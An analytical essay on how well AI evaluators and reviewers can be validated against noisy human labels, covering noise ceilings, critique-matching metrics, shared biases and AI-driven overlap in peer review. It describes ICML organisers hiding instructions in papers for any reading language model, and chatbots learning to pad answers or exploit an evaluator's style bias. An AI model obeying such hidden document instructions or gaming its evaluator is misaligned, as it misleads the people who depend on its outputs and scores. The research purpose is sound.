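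## What disagreement does and does not limit in an AI evaluator

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) comes close to the view that when people agree only weakly with each other, an AI evaluator can do no better. In that study, people and AI models labelled the outcomes of scientific questions, for example as answered or not addressed. Kappa between the human annotators was 0.17, which, according to the paper, "caps everything" because nobody can validate a judge against a reference that doesn't exist.

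Low agreement between critics limits how well an evaluator can score on a test. But that limit is well above the level at which two critics agree, and it applies to the test score, not to the evaluator's actual quality.

### The noise ceiling for verdicts

Suppose a reviewer's score has two parts:

score = shared opinion + personal deviation

The shared opinion is the average score that infinitely many similar reviewers would give. Each reviewer's deviation from it is random and independent of the others'. Reliability, r, is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from the shared opinion, and it equals the correlation between two reviewers' scores.

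A perfect evaluator, in this narrow sense, always gives the shared opinion. Its correlation with a single reviewer is

√r

If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, where r is between 0 and 1, a perfect evaluator's scores would have a higher correlation with either reviewer's, because only the reviewer's scores would be noisy, not both sets.

Averaging several reviewers' scores removes more of the noise. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the mean of k reviewers:

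r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The perfect evaluator's correlation with that mean is √r(k), the noise ceiling. A single journal reviewer has a reliability of 0.34, so the mean of three has a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61 and the noise ceiling is √0.61 = 0.78. The table also includes a reliability of 0.50, a reasonable estimate for one annotator of everyday AI answers before filtering.

| Correlation between | Reliability 0.34 | Reliability 0.50 |
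|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| One person and the mean of three others | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A perfect evaluator and one person | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| A perfect evaluator and the mean of three | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| A perfect evaluator and the mean of ten | 0.92 | 0.95 |

An evaluator that correlates at 0.45 with single journal reviewers therefore agrees with them more than they agree with each other, and still has room to improve. Dividing its correlation by the ceiling of 0.58 estimates its correlation with the reviewers' shared opinion, which is 0.45 / 0.58 = 0.77, compared with 0.58 for a human reviewer.

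The same thing happens with only two possible verdicts. If each annotator independently picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, two annotators agree on 68% of the pairs. An evaluator that is always right agrees with a single annotator 80% of the time and with a majority vote of five 94% of the time.

If we treat the kappa of 0.17 as a reliability, which is only roughly right, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.41 with one annotator. The mean of 20 annotators would have a reliability of 0.80, so validation would be expensive but possible, provided the annotators share an opinion to measure. The more convincing part of the paper's argument is that they may not if the labels are too vague. One annotator in the study agreed poorly with every other rater, human or AI, perhaps because they understood the labels differently. The paper recommends using fewer labels, with checkable conditions,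 and testing whether humans agree before scoring a judge.

### When an evaluator seems to beat people

Researchers often measure how closely an evaluator matches the average of several people's ratings, then compare that with how closely two people match each other. This favours the evaluator, because an average is less noisy than one person's rating. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the raters' mean in 93.4% of cases, while two raters came within one point of each other in 71.5%. The paper warns that these are different quantities, and that the results don't show superhuman ability at checking captions.

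An evaluator can look better or worse than a person depending on whether its ratings are compared with one person's or with the mean of several. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of task quality correlated at 0.418 with single human raters and at 0.519 with the mean of three. By the formula above, that increase implies a correlation of about 0.47 between two single human raters. The judges were therefore slightly below human level, but using their correlation with the mean would have made them look better than a person. To avoid this, the researchers set one rater aside and scored both that rater and the judges against the mean of the other two.

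In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators and an AI judge labelled 168 images, so the judge can be compared with individual annotators as well as with the group. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.531. Kappa between the judge and the annotators' majority verdict was 0.729, higher than for any pair of annotators. But the judge's kappa with individual annotators was only 0.532 to 0.581, about the same as theirs with each other. The judge's correlation with the mean of all four annotators was 0.698, while each annotator's correlation with the mean of the other three was 0.587 to 0.657. If the human kappa is roughly a single annotator's reliability, a perfect judge's correlation with the mean of all four would have been about 0.90. This judge was about as good as one more annotator, perhaps slightly better, which is similar to the paper's own conclusion.

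Some published ceilings are also too low. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), a study of 20 evaluation tasks, estimated the highest correlation a model could reach with the combined human ratings. Its estimate was the average correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings. The paper notes that models may exceed this bound because it is only an estimate, but a perfect evaluator could exceed it even without estimation error. With ten raters and a reliability of 0.34, a single rater correlates at 0.64 with the mean of all ten, while a perfect evaluator correlates at 0.92.

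The same evaluator's score can also vary widely with the cases in the test. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations with AI systems. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.755 where at most two of the five agreed on a label, 0.80 where three or four agreed, and 0.93 where all five did. Noisier labels explain some of this difference. The unanimous cases were probably also easier, so the judge may have made fewer real mistakes on them.

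An evaluator's rate of agreement with human labels can even be a lower limit on its accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves this for cases where, when the human label is wrong, the evaluator is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. In the following example, 20 of 100 human labels are wrong.

| | Right where the label is right | Right where the label is wrong | Agreement with labels | True accuracy |
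|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 74 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78% | 90% |
| Evaluator B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92% | 80% |

Evaluator A meets the condition and is better than its score. Evaluator B repeats most of the human mistakes, so its score is too high. A developer who looks only at agreement would choose B, the worse evaluator. The test can't show which case applies, because that would require knowing which labels are wrong.

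### When the reference is a list of faults

Critiques have a much lower ceiling than verdicts. A benchmark usually compares a model's items with a reference critique and calculates two percentages. *Precision* is the share of the model's items that match the reference, and *recall* is the model's coverage of the reference items. They are often combined into one number, *F1*:

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the model's critique + items in the reference)

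Gusev's matching of ICLR reviews leads to an estimate of 85 faults per paper, and the average reference has 7.2 items. For now, we assume that every item is valid and every fault is equally easy to find.

| Critic | Items | Expected matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every fault | 85 | 7.2 | 8% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Lists seven valid faults at random | 7 | 0.6 | 8% | 8% | 0.08 |
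| A second human reviewer | 7.2 | 0.6 | 8% | 8% | 0.08 |

A critic that finds every problem and never makes a mistake scores 0.16 out of 1. With a precision of 8%, it would normally appear to invent most of its complaints. A critic whose seven complaints are all valid scores 0.08, the same as a competent colleague of the person who wrote the reference.

If some faults are easier to notice than others, a less thorough critic can even score higher. The ICLR data also fit a paper with five faults that 30% of reviewers find and about 200 that hardly anyone finds. On such a paper, a critic that lists only the first five has an expected F1 of 0.25, while one that lists every fault gets about 0.07. A developer who selects models by this score will favour those that predict what a reviewer would mention, even if other models find more faults.

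Some models score far below 0.08. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared weaknesses written by Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, with those in human reviews from three collections. F1 was between 0.001 and 0.004. Incomplete reference reviews can't explain a score that low, since seven valid faults chosen at random should score at least 20 times higher.

The matching method is a likely cause of the low scores. The program counted two weaknesses as the same only if they shared enough single words and two-word phrases. "Too few participants" and "the sample is small" have no words in common, so they would not match. Yuan and colleagues caution that the low scores don't make the model's critiques invalid. Scoring one human review against another with the same program would help separate the effect of the matching from the quality of the model.

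The study has other evidence that the model's critiques were weaker. When the same model was given only a critique and had to predict whether the paper was accepted, it did better with human critiques than with its own. On ICLR papers, for example, it scored 0.55 with human critiques and 0.38 with its own, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this comparison favours the human critiques, because conference decisions depend partly on what reviewers write. If a model found a serious error that every reviewer missed, its critique would point towards rejection even though the conference accepted the paper.

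The number of criticisms an evaluator may give also limits its recall. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark whose reference contains only human criticisms that two scientists both judged correct, significant and well supported. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised 27% of them when limited to five items per paper and 42% when limited to 15, so the first figure was low partly because of the limit.

### Faults missing from the reference are unlabelled

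A reference critique shows that one person considered certain criticisms worth making. It doesn't show whether any other criticism is valid, unless the critic explicitly praised the same point. A criticism from the AI evaluator that matches nothing in the reference is therefore unlabelled, but ordinary precision counts it as false.

In Kim and colleagues' data, about 26% of the AI reviewers' items had no counterpart in any human review, but these were correct nearly as often as the rest. A benchmark that counted them all as errors would misjudge four in five of them.

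The criticisms that matched no human critique were just as well supported as the ones that did, but somewhat less important. Among the correct criticisms, scientists gave the highest significance rating to 57.6% of the unmatched ones and 63.5% of the matched ones. So a match with a human critique is weak evidence that a criticism matters, and almost no evidence that it is correct.

*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tries to fix the references by combining the comments of all reviewers of a paper, testing models separately on each category of comment, and identifying human comments that seem to be wrong. Combining reviews helps a good deal. Three ICLR reviews together contain about 20 different criticisms, so a critic that listed all 85 faults would have a precision of 23% instead of 8%, though it would still appear to be wrong about three quarters of the time.

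Reference items can also be false, which limits the recall an accurate critic can reach. Liu and colleagues checked the criticisms in NeurIPS reviews against the papers and found that about 34% of those with a clear verdict were refuted by the paper. If a third of a reference is wrong, a critic that makes only valid criticisms can't have a recall above about two thirds. The true share of wrong criticisms is probably lower, because the researchers used the final version of each paper. A fair complaint about a missing experiment would look false if the author added the experiment after the review.

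A better measure of precision would be the share of the model's items that are valid, whether or not the reference contains them. Kim and colleagues' benchmark measures this with an AI judge, which accepted 94% of GPT-5.4's items. But the judge may accept too many. It accepted 89% of the items from an older model, GPT-5.2, while the scientists in the main study gave full marks to only 60% of that model's items on nearly the same papers.

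### Whether noisy labels limit what a model learns

A ceiling on test scores need not be a ceiling on learning. Suppose a developer trains an evaluator on scores that each come from a single reviewer, and training minimises the squared difference between the evaluator's score and the reviewer's. If the reviewers' deviations are random, then on average

error against the labels = error against the shared opinion + noise

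The noise term doesn't depend on what the evaluator predicts, so the evaluator that best fits the noisy labels is the one that predicts the shared opinion. With enough examples, it can come closer to that opinion than any of the people who labelled the data, but its measured correlation with a single reviewer will still not exceed √r.

The evaluator doesn't need many labels for the same answer, as long as it can recognise that different answers have the same fault. If annotators independently judge a type of fault correctly 80% of the time, the majority of 13 labels is right 99% of the time, even if each label is for a different answer. Training on noisy labels therefore needs more data, and the noise does the most harm for rare faults because they appear in few examples.

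*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* cites a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who found that a simple statistical model trained to imitate experts' predictions could make better predictions than the experts. A likely reason is that the model applied the experts' own rule more consistently than they did.

Averaging removes only errors that go in different directions. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more labels will teach the evaluator that preference more reliably. An evaluator with enough capacity can also memorise individual labels, mistakes included, instead of learning what they have in common.

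Written critiques are a harder case because a model that imitates them learns to write what one reviewer might have written, rather than an average. If the estimate of 85 faults is right, a perfect imitator would list about seven in each critique and leave out the other 78, as people do. More training data would make the model a better imitator but wouldn't make its critiques more complete.

Omissions also don't cancel out the way errors in harshness can. A reviewer who is too harsh on one paper may be too lenient on the next, but noticing one fault doesn't make up for missing another. Suppose only one annotator in five warns that rice left out overnight can be dangerous, though the warning is valid every time. With enough examples, a model learns this rate quite accurately and includes the warning in about 20% of its critiques. If it instead produces only what most annotators would write,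 it will never include the warning.

The imitator may still have learned about the faults that a single critique leaves out. If it wrote ten critiques of a paper, and they varied as much as critiques from ten people, together they would cover about 50 of the 85 faults. The combined list would also contain more wrong criticisms than any single critique, so someone would have to check it. Rewarding a model for similarity to one reference critique has a related weakness, because the model gets no reward for a valid point that the annotator left out.

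### AI critiques that experts rate above human ones

Training may have limits, but some AI critiques already compare well with those of human experts. Kim and colleagues counted an item as "fully positive" if the scientist judged it correct, gave it the top rating for significance and found the evidence sufficient.

| Reviewer | Fully positive | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence |
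|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 48.2% | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 36.2% | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |

Of the three models' leads over the best human reviewer in the first column, only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. The result was closer when the scientists compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases.

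The largest problem with the comparison is that the reviews differed in length. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five items but used the human reviews at their original length. A reviewer limited to five points can leave out the weaker ones, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for AI. The published totals imply that the best human review contained about five fully positive items on average and GPT-5.2's about 2.4. An author would have found more useful criticisms in the human review, but also more that were not useful.

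The instructions also differed. The researchers told the AI reviewers to support each claim with quotations, which probably improved their ratings for evidence. This format made AI items easy to recognise, so the scientists' attitudes to AI could have influenced their ratings in either direction. Random disagreement between scientists matters less, because it largely averages out over 82 papers.

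The scientists' comments help to explain the lower correctness. In 54 of them, the scientists said the AI reviewer had criticised normal practice in the field, such as not publishing the internal data of a large physics experiment. In 37, they said it had complained that something was missing when the paper contained it. *CoCoReviewBench*, which uses machine-learning papers, likewise found that language models were correct less often than human reviewers.

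*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a more recent study, reports a much larger advantage for AI. It used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. Authors rated these expert reviews highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers in two setups, one with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and the other with a specially written prompt and web search.

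GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared 134 pairs of human and AI reviews with the source of each review hidden. In Dolan (2026), *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, a review won only if the judge chose it in both orders of presentation. In the main comparison, the judge was given only the two reviews. When it was also given the manuscript, the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

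Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors each judged the same ten pairs of reviews, with one AI review and one human review in each pair. The editors didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, and they chose the AI one in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. The AI reviews still did better when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length or had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

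Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that the editors may not have known the papers' fields well enough to judge the criticisms, and that a language model generated the dimensions for comparing the reviews. King and Worthington describe a smaller role for the model. Before comparing the reviews, it decided which review topics applied to each paper, so that a paper without figures would not be rated on its figures.

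The human check is also small. Its 30 judgements cover only ten pairs of reviews, so they are weaker evidence than judgements of 30 different pairs would be. For the other pairs, the result depends on an AI judge. That is a reason for caution because the AI judge in Kim and colleagues' benchmark was generous, although the editors' preferences were in the same direction as GPT-5.5's.

The two studies' results on correctness conflict. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, while King and Worthington's made far fewer than the human reviewers in their study. The newer model may be more accurate, but the studies also covered different fields and compared AI with different groups of human reviewers. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, whose results also conflict. In one, human reviewers for *BMJ Open* raised more detailed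 and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing who had written them.

Despite these problems, the two main studies are good evidence that AI critiques can match or exceed those of expert reviewers, at least on some measures of quality. They don't show that training on noisy human critiques produced this ability. Developers train general-purpose models on a wide range of text and on many tasks with checkable answers, and neither study separates the effect of human critiques from the rest. Some of the advantage may also come from effort. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers could open a paper's source code, and one scientist who praised this admitted rarely doing so because it takes so long.

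To find out what a model can learn from noisy critiques, researchers could take two copies of the same model and train one on critiques that each come from a single annotator. Both copies and the annotators would then critique new work, and experts would judge whether each criticism was valid without knowing who or what made it. If the trained copy made a larger share of valid criticisms than both the annotators and the untrained copy, it would have learned from the annotators' critiques to criticize more accurately than the annotators did. The experts would also need to count the serious faults each critic missed, because a model could raise its share of valid criticisms by mentioning only obvious faults.

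## Errors that critics share and averaging cannot remove

The shared opinion that sets the noise ceiling can be wrong. If most reviewers overrate long answers, collecting more scores makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

### Why ten critics can be hardly better than one

Suppose every piece of work has a correct score, the one a critic would give with full knowledge and enough time. We can then split a critic's error into two parts:

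error = b + individual deviation

Here b is the error that all the critics share. The individual deviations are independent, average out to zero and have a variance of s². The expected squared error of the mean of k critics is

b² + s² / k

More critics shrink the second term but leave the first as it was.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a garden shed needs planning permission. The answer is clear and friendly, but it relies on a rule that the government repealed last year, so it deserves 3 out of 10. Ten annotators who haven't heard of the repeal give it 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Their mean is 8, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5 to 8.5. A developer who saw such close agreement would have no reason to doubt the label.

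Ten other annotators know about the repeal but differ in how harshly they penalize the mistake. Their scores average 3, with a variance of 4.

| Annotators | Shared error (b) | Individual variance (s²) | Squared error of one | Squared error of the mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the repeal | 5 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 25.04 |
| Aware, but differing in strictness | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

In the unaware group, averaging ten annotators instead of using one reduces the squared error by about 1%. Annotators in the other group disagree with each other far more, but a single one of them is usually closer to the correct score than the mean of all ten unaware annotators. A filter for close agreement, like the one NVIDIA used, would keep the unaware group's label and might discard the other group's.

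Shared errors can raise reliability, because anything the critics have in common counts as a property of the work. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1 and the critics' individual deviations have a variance of 2. Reliability is then 1/3. Now suppose all the critics also share a bias, perhaps related to length, that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. Reliability rises to 2/4, or 0.50, but the correlation between one critic's scores and true quality falls from 0.58 to 0.50. Even the average of infinitely many critics would correlate with true quality at only 0.71.

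### The effective number of critics

Shared errors usually vary from one work to the next. The same critics may be too kind to a confident answer and too harsh on a hesitant one. In that case, we can describe the errors by their correlation, ρ, between two critics across many works. If each critic's errors have a variance of v, the shared part has a variance of ρv and the individual part (1 − ρ)v. Averaging reduces only the individual part, so the mean of k critics has an error variance of

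ρv + (1 − ρ)v / k

This is as accurate as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

critics with independent errors, a figure known as the effective number of critics.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 critics | 8 critics | 100 critics | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between critics' errors (ρ) is 0.3, eight critics count as about 2.6 independent ones, and a hundred count as just over three. Two good critics' scores should correlate even if their errors don't, because both scores depend on the quality of the work. Researchers therefore can't estimate ρ from the critics' scores alone and need the correct scores or a good substitute.

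Critics can also miss the same faults. If each of eight critics independently has a 30% chance of finding a fault, all eight will miss it only about 6% of the time. But if all eight find the same 30% of the faults, together they still miss 70%.

Overlap between critics' findings can at least give a lower limit on what the group has missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes an invented conference at which three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. These counts alone don't show how many of the other 800 papers are acceptable. The three reviewers may have found all the acceptable papers or as few as 13% of them.

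The overlaps between their nominations help estimate how many acceptable papers all three reviewers missed. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, 30 were nominated only by the first, 30 only by the second and six by both. If the first two reviewers choose independently, all three missed another 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. If the reviewers tend to overlook the same papers, the true number is higher, so the three found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%. To learn how many more they missed, the conference would have to send some of the 800 rejected papers to experts.

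### Biases that human critics share

Researchers can detect a shared bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues gave some evaluators original peer reviews and others the same reviews with extra text that added no information. The evaluators rated the longer versions higher. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found a similar pattern at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Each additional 1,000 characters in a paper's reviews was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher from the area chair, on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. This is only a correlation, and the longer reviews may have been more useful, though the NeurIPS trial ruled out that explanation for its own result.

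An AI evaluator trained on such ratings would reward padding, and a chatbot trained against that evaluator would learn to pad its answers. If the developer had also used the ratings to choose which human critiques the evaluator should imitate, the evaluator's own critiques would probably grow longer too. The developer can run the same kind of test on the evaluator by adding empty sentences to an answer and checking whether its score rises.

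Author prestige also affects reviewers. At a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had four people review each paper, but only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations. Compared with the other two, these reviewers had odds of recommending acceptance that were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) cites this experiment as one reason to examine the human scores before using them to judge a model.

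An evaluator that learned from such scores might add points for a famous name. Hiding the names might not remove the bias, because papers from prestigious groups share other features, such as very large experiments, and the evaluator could learn to reward those instead. Annotators of AI answers usually don't know which model wrote an answer, so the nearest equivalent to a famous name may be a mention of a well-known university or journal in the answer.

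It is unclear how strongly current models favour prestige. King and Worthington cite research in which models favoured authors for their institution, seniority or fame. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), author identity had a minimal effect on AI reviews, but the models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that the researchers had not provided.

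Critics also tend to favour results that fit their own views. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney published an experiment in which 75 journal reviewers received manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were harsher when the results contradicted their theoretical position. Averaging partly cancels this bias if half the critics hold one view and half hold the opposite view. But if a company recruits all its annotators from one country or profession, they may lean the same way on some questions, and averaging would not remove that shared bias.

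A trained evaluator would probably show this bias in its critiques as well as its verdicts, finding more faults in the reasoning of answers whose conclusions the annotators disliked. A developer could test for this with pairs of answers that have equally good arguments but opposite conclusions.

Incentives can bias all critics in the same direction, whatever their views. The NVIDIA editors who had to rewrite faulty answers sometimes passed over serious faults, apparently because admitting them meant more work. An evaluator trained on the editors' judgements would be least reliable on the faults that take longest to fix. Hiring more editors on the same terms would not help, but having different people report and repair the faults would.

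People who receive a critique have their own incentives. In the NeurIPS study, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers, even after accounting for review length and quality. If a developer rewards an evaluator for critiques that recipients like, the evaluator is likely to become too lenient.

Close agreement with human scores does not rule out any of these biases. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers on 504 ICLR papers by measuring how far each reviewer's score was from the mean score given by the paper's other human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the human reviewers 0.835. *Style over Substance?* warns that a model can do well on this test and still favour certain ways of writing. The measure also favours cautious reviewers, because someone who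 gave every paper a middling score would rarely be far from the mean. Claude did better than that, since its scores also predicted which papers the conference accepted, though not very accurately.

### AI text in supposedly human critiques

Critics who never speak to each other can still make the same errors if they consult the same AI system. Peer reviews at ICLR have recently become much more alike, and AI use seems to be one of the causes. Gusev compared the 2026 and 2027 reviews at the same stage of the process.

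| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Criticisms that two reviewers share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different criticisms in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New criticisms in the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |

Reviewers wrote as many criticisms as before, but more of those criticisms were repeats. Overlap also rose at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML in 2026. Among journals, it rose most at F1000 and PLOS.

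Gusev tested whether AI text contributes to the overlap between reviews by running a detector called MELD on them and comparing pairs of reviews of the same paper. At ICLR in 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged as written or edited by AI overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews. The gap was 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 5.4 points across five journal sources. Comparing reviews of the same paper matters because some papers have more obvious faults than others.

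Overlap between two unflagged ICLR reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so flagged reviews do not account for the whole increase. If overlap had risen by only that much for every pair, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The remaining 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, either because they became more common or because they became more alike. Some of the rise among unflagged reviews may come from AI use that the detector missed.

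Gusev tested several other explanations, including that reviews written in the same AI style might be easier for a program to match. Overlap rose by only 0.5 points when a model polished the language of human reviews from before 2023, and by 0.9 points when it rewrote them from an outline of each review. Style can therefore explain only part of the gap.

Another possibility is that MELD flags people who make common criticisms, whether or not they use AI. If so, reviews from before ChatGPT that resemble AI text should also overlap more than others. Gusev flagged the 45% of reviews from 2020–2023 that MELD scored as most like AI text, and these overlapped no more than the rest in any year except 2023, when they overlapped 0.2 points more. The gap also appeared at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML with a second detector, which flags fewer reviews. The rise from 2026 to 2027 appeared with all four models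 that Gusev used to extract and match the criticisms, and ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 points in the sample they all processed.

Gusev set MELD's threshold so that the detector flagged at most 0.4% of any venue's pre-2023 reviews, and it flagged all of 5,000 AI-generated reviews. But it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag doesn't show that AI supplied the criticisms. MELD may also flag too many recent reviews if its developers trained it on some of the older ones. The comparison can't show that AI use causes overlap, because reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't.

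Gusev also cites evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. A study by Ghosh, Saim and Jiang found that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. It seems more likely that reviewers were using AI than that so many of them started reading appendices more closely in the same year.

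### What the ICML trial tested

The randomized trial at ICML 2026 may seem to contradict these findings. Kim, Deng and colleagues compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors were willing to accept either policy, they assigned a random 10% to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

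The trial compared two policies rather than AI use with no AI use, and the two groups differed less than the rules suggest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The ban did change behaviour, since a detector classified 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to it as human-written, compared with 35% for those assigned to the permissive policy.

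Reviewers' errors can also become more correlated without changing the average score or the acceptance rate, if a model makes reviewers too kind to some papers and too harsh on others. Stronger correlation should spread papers' average scores further apart, because fewer errors cancel out. The standard deviation was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 under the ban, so the scores show no sign of stronger correlation. The trial did not measure whether reviewers raised the same criticisms.

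A ban on AI would be just as hard to enforce among paid annotators. The ICML organisers gave reviewers under the ban papers with hidden instructions that told any language model reading the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This method almost never flags an innocent reviewer, but it flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using AI. A company could hide similar instructions in the answers it sends to annotators, but it would probably catch a similarly small share of the AI use.

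### Why rising agreement is a warning

More agreement between reviewers would be an improvement if it came from finding more of the serious faults. Gusev did not check which criticisms were valid, so the ICLR data can't rule this out. But reviews list as many criticisms as before, and three reviews of a paper now contain fewer different ones. If AI use is responsible for part of the overlap, that part isn't independent confirmation, because two reviewers who paste in the same model's complaint are giving a single opinion.

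The fault-counting formula shows how misleading such agreement can be. It divides the square of the average list length by the number of shared items, which gave 85 faults per paper for ICLR 2026 and gives 7.31² / 1.10 = 49 for 2027. Papers probably didn't lose over 40% of their faults within a year. The formula assumes that critics work independently, so when they rely on the same source, it overstates how thorough each one is.

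If AI systems wrote some of the reference critiques, an evaluator similar to those systems will match those critiques more often and get a higher score without finding more faults. Training on such critiques also teaches the evaluator another model's habits and omissions, while the developer believes humans wrote them.

### How alike AI critics are

Developers who replace people with several AI critics may get less correction between models than they hope for, because models from different companies raise the same points more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared reviews from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on their 82 *Nature*-family papers. About 21% of the item pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

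Part of this sixfold difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging 4.2 items against 8.8 for the human ones, and the share of matching pairs falls as lists grow. If each item matches at most one item in the other review, a 21% share of matching pairs means that one AI reviewer raises up to 88% of another's items. Human reviewers raised 26% of each other's items, so by this measure the difference is at most a little over threefold. Some of the remaining difference may come from the set-up, because all three models had the same instructions and a limit of five items, which encourages them to pick the most conspicuous faults.

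The similarity reduces the value of adding more AI reviewers. One AI reviewer covered about 27% of the human criticisms on average, and all three together covered 46%. With the same individual coverage, three independent reviewers would have covered 61% and two would have covered 47%, so the three AI reviewers covered about as much as two independent ones would. Human panels would also fall somewhat short of the independent figure, because some faults are harder to find than others. Including a single AI reviewer on a human panel is less of a problem, because its items matched a human reviewer's in 5% of pairs, only slightly more than another human's would.

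In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR papers and found that the AI reviews agreed too much, within and across papers. Having a language model rewrite a paper could also raise its AI scores significantly. If several evaluators overrate the same style, a chatbot that learns to exploit one may fool them all.

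### What eight AI reviewers are worth

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) provides the most direct measurement of shared errors in scores. Up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's score agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human's did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

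If eight critics count as 2.4 to 3.0 reviewers, the formula for the effective number gives a correlation ρ of roughly 0.24 to 0.33. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only three or four reviewers. The actual correlation is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation treats the human reviewers' errors as independent.

"Error" here means a departure from human ratings, so a real flaw that all eight models noticed and the human reviewers missed would count as a shared error. This may happen fairly often, since experts have sometimes rated AI critiques above human ones. The results therefore don't show that eight models judge papers less accurately than three people.

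Even after pooling their reviews, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Whether eight people would do better depends on how strictly one matches criticisms. Eight people working independently would miss about 9% of another reviewer's criticisms at the coverage found among *Nature* reviewers, but 49% at the much lower coverage that Gusev's rule gives for ICLR 2026.

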